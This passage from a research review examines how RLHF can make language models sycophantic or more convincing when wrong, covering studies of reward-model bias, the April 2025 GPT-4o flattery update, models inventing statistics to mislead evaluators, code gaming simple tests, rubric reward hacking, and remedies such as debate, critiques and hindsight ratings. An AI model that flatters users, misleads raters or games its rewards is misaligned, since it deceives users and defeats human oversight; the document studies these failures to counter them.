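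Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the gap predicts how selection affects sycophancy, using answers from a different model. As N increased, best-of-N made sycophantic answers more common on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less common where corrections had scored higher. They used the same reward model to measure the gap and choose the answers, so some success was almost guaranteed. The test does show that a gap measured on one model's answers carried over to another's. It doesn't show that raters caused the gap, because they didn't examine the votes behind the reward models.

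A version of the second model that had gone through full reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version before it. This also fits the theory, but comparing two finished models can't show which part of the training caused the increase.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts an amount λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the one closest to the ordinary trained policy uses

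λ = max(0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)),

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages defined earlier, with agreement as the trait. Applied to confident wrong answers in the two-answer Suez example, λ would be 0.12, and their share would stay at 50% however hard the training pushed.

They didn't try this penalty in training. Using it would require reliably detecting agreement, which is often implicit, and knowing that the user's belief is false. A developer who could tell when the user's belief is false could simply reward correct answers. The penalty also doesn't reduce any sycophancy the starting model already had.

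### Sycophancy from data that don't favour agreement

The theory explains what training does with a reward, but a reward can favour sycophancy for reasons unrelated to raters. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, followed the open model OLMo-3-7B through its training. They gave it 1,000 exam questions that it could answer correctly, then had a user push back. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

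In the preference data, an AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. On a simple reading of Shapira and colleagues' account, training on such data should have made the model less sycophantic.

Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that had written the answers. In about half the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. Reversing the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, lowered the rate to 0.6%.

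They then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Removing the 60,000 training pairs that looked most responsible made little difference, so the signal seems to be spread thinly across the dataset.

This needn't contradict the formula for the trained policy. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones, DPO's implied reward will favour whatever the first model is more likely to write than the second. The gap could then come from differences between the two models' writing, even if no rater preferred agreement. Blank and colleagues studied only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of pushback. Even so, their result means that a rise in sycophancy after preference training isn't enough to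 show that the raters caused it.

Sycophancy does not always rise, either. In the official versions of Tülu 3, another open model, it fell slightly after DPO. That model's preference data came from an AI judge choosing among answers from many models. When Blank and colleagues repeated the training with answers from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

The evidence on tone is thinner and also mixed. Hosking and colleagues offered preliminary evidence that RLHF makes answers disproportionately more assertive. But in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary RLHF didn't change a small Llama model's stated confidence, even though they used a reward model from Skywork, whose models penalised hedges in Fein and colleagues' tests. A bias in a reward model therefore doesn't always appear in the policy trained on it.

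### When wrong answers became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested on two tasks whether people find a trained model's mistakes harder to spot. None of the experiments above measured this.

In the first, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. It had been trained with one of two reward models, one that learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and one that learned from Chatbot Arena votes. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens it was far too long to read carefully in that time.

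In the second task, programming, ten students had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. A pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They did not use a reward model.

The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts on both tasks. For each task, they judged answers to 250 questions from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced each answer. The figures for wrong answers cover only the questions that both versions got wrong.

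| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | Mistaken verdicts before | Mistaken verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while the models' accuracy hardly improved. The evaluators weren't getting lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

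The trained reading model's invented evidence was more believable than the original model's, and its arguments were more consistent. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The original model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves, which exposed the errors. This looks like attribute substitution, with evaluators judging whether an argument was coherent instead of whether its conclusion was true.

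Fluency doesn't explain the results for programs. After training, the incorrect programs were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, but evaluators accepted them more often. This was apparently because evaluators gave up on following the code and relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. This may still be substitution, with passing tests as the cue, since "Does it pass my tests?" is an easier question than "Is it correct?"

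### Problems with the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on Wen and colleagues' code and found problems in it, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). During training, the code cut each passage off after about 482 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the passage.

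Under these conditions, the policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it from the passage, so sounding persuasive was almost the only way to raise the score. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repaired the version that used Chatbot Arena votes by giving the policy and the reward model the full passages, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas before these changes it had stayed near 50%.

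When Chandna and colleagues went back to the passages with missing text but kept their other changes, accuracy returned to little better than chance. In their rerun of the original, the reward had risen while accuracy fell, but that did not happen here. They claim that the missing text entirely explains that pattern, but the new model or the reasoning step seems to have mattered too.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, was published with a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. That setup is reasonable to study, but it differs from the standard RLHF pipeline that their paper claims to have tested.

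The critique weakens the study without overturning it. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether people would miss the repaired model's remaining errors more or less often than before. They also didn't retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of its prompts had been cut short. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers after training, but it is unclear whether they would if the reward model had a reasonable chance of recognising a correct answer. In the Suez example, raising the raters' preference for the correct answer from 52% to 70% reversed the outcome.

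*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar mix of higher ratings and worse content. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers got the top satisfaction rating, but four kinds of misleading language became more common. On political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2% and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 4.1%. Weasel words make a claim vaguer, so training on satisfaction ratings doesn't always make a model sound more certain. These measurements cover the answers' wording, so they can't show whether readers believed the answers.

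### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company also believed that user feedback had probably added to the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

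In theory, sycophancy could start to grow when a developer changes the weights on two rewards, even if neither reward becomes more biased. When the rewards are combined, the average gap between agreeing and correcting answers is the weighted sum of the gaps in each. Suppose the main reward favours correction by 0.3 and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour agreement by 0.5 (both figures invented). The total favours correction by 0.14 if the weights are 80% and 20%, but favours agreement by 0.02 if they are 60% and 40%.

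Thumbs ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent raters, because someone who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it. The GPT-4o episode fits this conjecture but doesn't test it, since OpenAI reported no comparison with independent raters.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good but didn't test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The measures OpenAI usually uses in such trials include thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing would probably do well on them.

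An incident like this can show that a change in training made a widely used model noticeably more sycophantic and that the developer's ordinary checks didn't stop it. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the incident can't show which change was responsible, and OpenAI called its own explanation an "early assessment". To isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it would have had to train the same model again without them and compare the two.

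The incident is even weaker evidence about attribute substitution. A user who clicks thumbs-up may have mistaken a flattering answer for an accurate one, or may just have enjoyed it. Users aren't asked whether the answer is correct, and much of what went wrong, such as encouragement to act on an impulse, had little to do with correctness.

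## Trials of rating tasks designed to resist substitution

Raters judge facts somewhat better when they can see relevant evidence, but if they also see an AI's verdict, they often repeat its mistakes. Scoring each property separately can weaken some biases, but it takes longer and can introduce new ones. Most of the trials measured accuracy without varying an answer's tone or fluency, so they can show that a design helps raters find the right answer, but not that it does so by stopping them from relying on such cues.

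Each of Kahneman and Frederick's conditions for substitution suggests a remedy. Developers can make correctness easier to judge, make the cue that raters substitute for it harder to notice, or get raters to question their first impression.

### Evidence and fact-checks

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers tested several kinds of help for raters (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Crowdworkers judged whether single sentences from the chatbot Gemini's answers were accurate, and could search the web. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched for evidence, selected passages, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It got 87.7% of sentences right, compared with 75.1% for the average crowdworker. But it got 60.5% right on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. People did better than the fact-checker there, so the researchers used these sentences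 for the main comparison of different kinds of help.

Unaided crowdworkers got 69.3% of the hard sentences right, and those who saw the fact-checker's search results and selected passages got 73.3%. No other kind of help produced a clear improvement. Crowdworkers who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict got about 85% right when the verdict was correct, but did worse than unaided crowdworkers when it was wrong. Search results and passages alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right, and did no harm where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

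Raters who relied on the assistant's verdict may have been substituting an easier question, "What did the assistant conclude?", for "Is this sentence accurate?" They did so even though the instructions warned them in several places that the assistant could be wrong or misleading. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found a similar effect in a subjective labelling task with 410 annotators. AI suggestions shifted the annotators' labels towards the AI's and made the annotators more confident, but no faster.

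By a later round, raters from the same pool had more experience, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them evidence no longer made a detectable difference on the hard sentences, and showing them the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy.

For the Suez pair, an assistant could show the rater a passage saying that digging began in 1859 and the canal opened in 1869. The rater could then choose between the dates without relying on tone. In the earlier worked example, better checking was enough to reverse the effect of training. Jain and colleagues' raters completed about 14 hard sentences an hour, but that average includes unaided raters, so it doesn't show how much time the evidence added. The design still fails when the search finds nothing useful, and a rater who skims a passage that mentions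 only 1859 could become more confident in the wrong answer.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave AI judges the ability to search the web and run code, which made their choices more accurate in many cases but not all.

### Critiques

A critique points out specific flaws that a rater can check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, although these reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

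CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its comments wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless".

McAleese and colleagues warn that style affects which critiques people prefer, and that people may struggle to verify an obscure criticism. Deliberately inserting bugs helped with both problems, because raters could see a description of the bug and check whether each critique had caught it. Developers could test raters the same way, by planting an error in a confidently worded answer and checking which raters notice it.

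If a critique is itself hard to judge, someone can criticise the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this with people and exam questions. On one set of mathematics questions, people were right 53.1% of the time when they assessed an AI's answers and 56.3% when they assessed an AI's critiques of answers. In a test with English exam questions, people took 22.4 minutes per question when they answered it themselves and 15.5 minutes when they assessed critiques, which is still far too long for most rating work.

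### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Supporters of debate hope that lies will be harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser, which argues for whichever answer they assign it, true or false. Ordinary rating resembles the single-adviser setup, since a chatbot's answer presents only its own case.

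In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 with one format or the other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known science and technology. The table shows how often judges were right before and after they received the AI's arguments.

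| Study and format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, when a single adviser argued for the wrong side against people who had started out right, only 49.3% of them kept the right answer. Among people with mainstream views about COVID-19, someone switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6% of sessions with a debate.

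About half of the 16-point rise in accuracy in Carro and colleagues' debates could have come from guessing. Each question had two options, so judges who guessed again would have improved from 41.3% to about 50%. The final figure appears to represent 53 of 92 judges, and guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was well within chance (p = 1.0).

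Debate didn't help the raters in Jain and colleagues' study. In a single round, they saw one fact-checking report in favour of a sentence and another against it. Their accuracy was no better than without help, and significantly lower than with evidence alone. The raters could search the web, so the two reports may have contained little that they couldn't find themselves. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier experiments suggests a similar explanation, since debate had helped when the debaters could read a source that the judge couldn't see.

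Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance.

Tone may be a weaker cue in debate, because the same model argues both sides under the same instructions and should sound about equally sure on each. None of these studies tested that explanation. Debate is slow, and Rahman and colleagues' tasks took about 11 minutes each.

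### Ratings given after the outcome

A rater can judge advice more easily after seeing what happened to someone who followed it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*). In their main example, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the product details. In ordinary RLHF, the rater judges the conversation as soon as it ends. In RLHS, a language model first simulates what happens after the customer decides, and the rater takes the simulated outcome into account.

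Let z be the impression that the conversation leaves on the customer. Let U(s, z) be how well the customer can expect to do if the facts are s and they act on that impression. A rater who judges immediately is estimating

V_now = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the rater's beliefs after the conversation.

With hindsight, the value becomes

V_later = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from a model of the world that hasn't seen the conversation.

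The chatbot can raise both V_now and V_later by helping the customer choose well. It can also raise V_now, but not V_later, by making the rater believe something false about the product. Using V_later therefore gives the chatbot no reason to mislead the rater, even if the simulator makes mistakes.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the product they had bought met their requirement, and rated the chatbot again. The utility score was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

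| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants were almost equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, so immediate ratings would hardly have distinguished them. Once people knew the outcome, the first chatbot's rating fell by more than a point. If they had simply liked its manner, they would have had less reason to change their minds.

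People in the study did better with the trained chatbot, but the ratings used to train it came from a language model, so human raters might not produce the same training data. Participants also couldn't inspect the products, so they may have believed the chatbot, whatever its tone, because it was their only source of information. And many answers have no outcome that a rater can wait for or a model can reliably simulate.

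### Hiding or reversing the cue

Raters can't choose between two answers by style if both have the same style. Zhou and colleagues developed a way to make such pairs for their study of language bias in AI judges. They gave GPT-4.1 two answers to a question and a sample of a judge's own writing. GPT-4.1 rewrote both answers in the judge's style, marked the part that carried the substance, and checked that everything else was identical. Zhou and colleagues used the pairs to measure perplexity, not to improve ratings, so the method is still untested as a remedy.

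Rewriting the Suez pair in the same tone would give "The Suez Canal opened in 1859" and "The Suez Canal opened in 1869." In the worked example, raters who mostly guessed chose the right answer 47% of the time with the original wording. Removing the misleading difference in tone would raise that to 52%, which is still close to chance because the raters don't know when the canal opened. The rewriting adds almost no time for the rater, but someone has to check that it hasn't changed the content.

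It would also remove useful information, since well-placed hedges helped participants in Poelitz and colleagues' study reject wrong moves. A rater who never sees hedges can't reward a model for using them well, so developers would have to judge that separately. Rewriting could also make a bad answer look better, since *Lost Before Translation* found that texts became more convincing after AI models repeatedly rewrote them.

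Formatting is easier to hide from raters than tone. Raters in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) received the unformatted text, in which bold type and headings appear only as symbols, with guidelines to ignore the symbols. This makes formatting less attractive, but raters can still recognize a long list.

Researchers can also reverse a cue to see how much raters depend on it. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written when told to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The lawyers chose the document meant to be better 66.9% of the time, but the documents meant to be better were also usually longer. The researchers then generated new versions of the weaker documents to reverse which one in each pair was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimated that about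 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of that may reflect sound judgment, because a thorough legal analysis often needs more words.

### Accuracy prompts, warnings and separate assessments

Asking people to think about accuracy can reduce the illusory truth effect. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, had some participants rate the truth of statements when first reading them. Repetition did not make falsehoods more believable to these participants when they knew enough to reject them. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017), in *Unveiling the Truth*, found that warning people about the effect weakened it but did not remove it.

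This suggests that a reminder to consider accuracy will help a rater who once learned that the canal opened in 1869 more than one who never did. The reminder takes a few seconds, so it may be worth including even if the benefit is small. But instructions have often failed in rating experiments. Raters in Jain and colleagues' study followed wrong verdicts despite the warnings, and AI judges in Zhou and colleagues' study favoured English answers even after being told to ignore language.

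Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) proposed a more demanding approach, the mediating assessments protocol, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. They wanted to stop executives from forming an early overall impression and then interpreting everything else to fit it. The decision-makers agree in advance on the properties that matter, use facts to assess each one separately, and make an overall judgment only when they have all the assessments. That judgment can still draw on intuition and doesn't have to be an average of the scores.

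A rater using the protocol on the Suez pair would first score how likely each date is to be right, then how clear and how direct each answer is, and only then choose. The rater could still prefer the direct answer, but only after considering the dates. If the rater scores 1869 as more likely but picks 1859 anyway, developers can see that correctness wasn't the reason.

The main weakness is that tone can influence the accuracy score. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers marked misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, even though they were rating separate types of error. The researchers suspect that first impressions were responsible and suggest more precise instructions, several examples and training. Having different people score different properties would keep opinions of style out of the accuracy score only if the accuracy raters couldn't see the style. The protocol is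 also slow. In a comparable task, Yang and colleagues' lawyers took a median of 4.7 minutes to score one legal document against a list of criteria, compared with 1.9 minutes to choose directly between two documents.

### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric is a list of criteria that a rater scores one by one, often with a yes or no. Unlike the mediating assessments protocol, a rubric usually produces the final score by adding up the points. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study used rubrics written by experts, but the resulting scores put the better document ahead in only 54.2% of comparisons, counting ties as half. On about three-quarters of the criteria, documents of different quality got the same score.

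Direct choice's 66.9% is much higher than the rubrics' result, but it falls to about 56%, close to the rubrics' result, if the part of the lawyers' advantage associated with length is removed. This calculation is rough, since length may have affected the rubric scores too. The intended quality levels came from instructions to the AI that mostly concerned depth and clarity, so the study can't show which method is better at detecting false claims. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to inform a direct comparison, which is close to what Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony propose.

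Some evidence suggests that rubrics keep AI judges from rewarding length for its own sake. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), all six judges gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, probably because those answers met more of the criteria. But one model's answers were more than twice as long as another's, and their average scores were almost equal (0.868 and 0.875). This comparison didn't use pairs of answers that differed only in length, so a small bonus for length could still have offset slightly worse content.

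Scoring each criterion separately also seems to reduce the halo effect in AI judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had judges score Brazilian exam essays on five skills and measured how strongly the scores correlated beyond what the essays' quality would explain. Using five requests, one per skill, instead of a single request lowered the typical correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. Sunkavalli couldn't establish whether AI judges have a stronger halo effect than trained people, because the comparison reversed when both scored the same kind of essay.

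Separate scoring didn't reduce every bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied AI judges' preference for their own answers, which may be partly a preference for familiar text. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. The bias was much weaker with rubrics than with direct comparisons, but slightly stronger when judges were given one criterion at a time than when they were given the whole list. Combining several judges' verdicts reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

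An AI judge's verdicts can also depend on the order of a rubric's criteria and on minor changes in their wording, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). Detailed rubrics helped with reasoning tasks but hurt with coding tasks when they introduced irrelevant criteria. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that short keyword-based prompts generally worked better than long rubrics for scoring individual essay traits.

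A badly written criterion can build substitution into the task. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes criteria that reward a surface feature, such as length, section headings, hedging or mentioning a term without being right about it. "Gives the year the Suez Canal opened" has this flaw if a rater will accept any year. "Says that the canal opened in 1869" avoids it, but only because the rubric's writer has already looked up the date. A good rubric therefore moves much of the checking from the rater to the writer. This saves work when many answers to the same question need a score, but it saves little when each question appears only once.

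Rubrics can also leave out what matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorted 12,956 criteria and found that most of the reward depended on what an answer contained rather than what it avoided. A model trained on rubric scores met 42.5% of the criteria about what to include, up from 27.6% before training, but its score on the criteria about what to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers also became longer and made more incorrect claims. This doesn't prove that the rubrics caused the errors, but adding claims is an obvious way to satisfy a checklist. In one case described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the original.

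### Choosing who rates

An expert who knows the answer doesn't need a cue to judge correctness. Wu and Aji's better-educated raters penalised false answers more than crowdworkers did, although the questions didn't require specialist knowledge. Yang and colleagues' lawyers had relevant expertise, but much of their success in direct comparisons was still associated with length. Experts are also expensive. Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' 242 hours at about $48,500.

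Practice may be a cheaper way to improve raters, since Jain and colleagues' crowdworkers became more accurate between rounds. But that comparison wasn't randomised, so the less able raters may have dropped out. Taking a majority vote also helped. In the first round, it was right on 80.6% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But a majority vote won't help if most raters trust the same confident answer.

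Developers can also reserve human judgment for the cases where it helps most. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and used people's majority verdict on the other 280 of 1,918 sentences. Accuracy was 89.3% when people judged without help and 91.3% when they also saw evidence, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. The method relies on the fact-checker having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, because people don't review its confident verdicts.

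Shapira and colleagues propose choosing raters who didn't write the prompt, since these raters are less likely to share its author's false beliefs. But they suggest that raters may also favour agreement because it seems kind or supportive, even when they don't share the user's view, and changing the rater wouldn't prevent that.

They haven't tested the proposal. A direct test would have the author of each prompt and an independent rater judge the same pair of answers, with the author's belief sometimes true and sometimes false. If prompt authors chose answers that agreed with their false beliefs more often than the independent raters did, that would support the proposal. But an independent rater would know less about what the author wanted, so developers might still need the author to judge whether the answer was useful.

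## Trials of corrections to reward models and training

Developers can leave raters' judgments as they are and change what a model learns from them. Several such corrections weaken a reward model's preference for length or stated confidence, but it is less clear that they improve the model trained with it. In one experiment, a length penalty shortened answers but made them less accurate. Tests of the reward model alone couldn't have ruled out that loss of accuracy. Developers can avoid relying on raters' impressions by checking answers and rewarding the correct ones, but many questions have no answer that developers can check.

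This family includes Fein and colleagues' removal of a hedging direction from reward models' activations, Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining on counterfactual pairs, and Shapira and colleagues' penalty on agreement with false beliefs.

### Rewarding confidence only in good answers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues made an early attempt to correct reward models' preference for confidence. They took answers from a standard test set for reward models and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each. Each answer appeared once with a random score from 7 to 10 and once with one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently rated the version with the higher confidence score above the other, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair.

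One of their two fixes retrains the reward model. It takes the better and worse answers from each preference pair and attaches a high and a low confidence score to each. Training then minimises

−log σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − log σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high)).

The reward model learns to score high confidence above low confidence on the better answer, and low above high on the worse one.

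The other fix leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the policy trains. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, scores the rest as r̂, and compares that score with a running average r̄ of recent scores. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the policy receives

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5).

With a running average of 1, an answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 if it states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%. Stating higher confidence therefore raises the reward only when the answer scores above the running average.

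Leng and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The table gives some of their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered without reasoning first.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary RLHF | Calibration error, ordinary RLHF | Calibration error, retrained reward model | Calibration error, adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
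| Science questions | 91.1% | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Common-sense questions | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| Common misconceptions | 46.5% | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| School mathematics | 11.0% | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 |

Both fixes lowered the error on all four tasks, and accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. But the improvement was small on mathematics, where it was most needed. The figures imply that both corrected models still stated about 90% confidence or more while getting nearly 90% of the answers wrong.

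A model can also reduce its calibration error by stating less confidence in every answer, which doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC of stated confidence measures how well confidence separates the two. Retraining the reward model raised the AUC on three of the six tasks in this setting and lowered it on three, while adjusting the scores raised it on four and lowered it on two. Much of the gain in calibration may therefore come from lower confidence overall.

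Leng and colleagues attribute overconfidence after RLHF to the reward models' bias, but their results are mixed on whether RLHF worsened calibration. Ordinary RLHF lowered the Llama model's calibration error on four of the six tasks. It raised a Mistral model's error on five of the six, each time by less than 0.02.

Neither fix uses information about which answers are true. If raters had chosen the answer that dates the Suez Canal to 1859, the retrained reward model would learn to give that answer more points when it was stated with high confidence. The adjusted reward is also linear in s, so a model whose expected score is above average does best by stating 100% confidence, even if it has only a 60% chance of being right.

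### Giving suspect ratings less weight

If some votes reflect a cognitive bias, a developer could let them count for less. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* does this by adding a weight w to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w(r_A − r_B)), with w = σ(k(θ − D)).

Here D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a bias. The threshold θ sets where the weight starts to drop, and k sets how sharply. If θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.02 and a choice with D = 0.1 gets 0.98. At the start of training, three choices with D = 0.9 would together affect the scores only about a twentieth as much as one choice with D = 0.1.

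D depends on both the question and the answer the rater chose. A rater who avoids the trap in a tricky question therefore keeps almost full weight, and the reward model can still learn from that question.

The main trial used about 29,000 multiple-choice test cases designed to elicit errors such as anchoring. Simulated raters preferred the biased option three times out of four. A Mistral model chose the unbiased option 42.4% of the time before training and 1.8% after training on these votes, all weighted equally. After training with the judge's weights instead, it chose the unbiased option 67.6% of the time, and its accuracy on a separate test of common misconceptions hardly changed.

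This large effect depends on the judge correctly identifying the biased option. The weights improved results by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most 1 point for the four types on which it was less than 55% accurate. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was usually wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those.

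The trial had no human raters and didn't vary an answer's tone or fluency. The judge would probably give a vote for the 1859 answer a low weight only if it could identify the date as wrong, and in that case a developer could ask it for the date instead. AI judges also tend to mark down hedged answers, so a judge might not give a low weight to a vote for the confident one.

### Separating length from content

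Other methods separate an unwanted cue from the rest of an answer inside the reward model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, did this for length. Their reward model produces a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L, and the sum of the two has to predict raters' choices. Training also minimises

|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length),

which pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards 0 and the length score's towards 1. The developers then discard r_L and train the policy on r_Q alone.

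*ODIN* almost eliminated the correlation between reward and answer length. Judges, mainly AI, also scored its policies higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model when the answers were equally long. Lamparth and colleagues describe two re-tests by other teams that found no such benefit, though neither is decisive. In one, the *ODIN* policy won 28% of comparisons and lost 31%, but its answers were about a fifth shorter than its rival's. In the other, the *ODIN* policy did worse than the model it was trained from, so the training may have failed.

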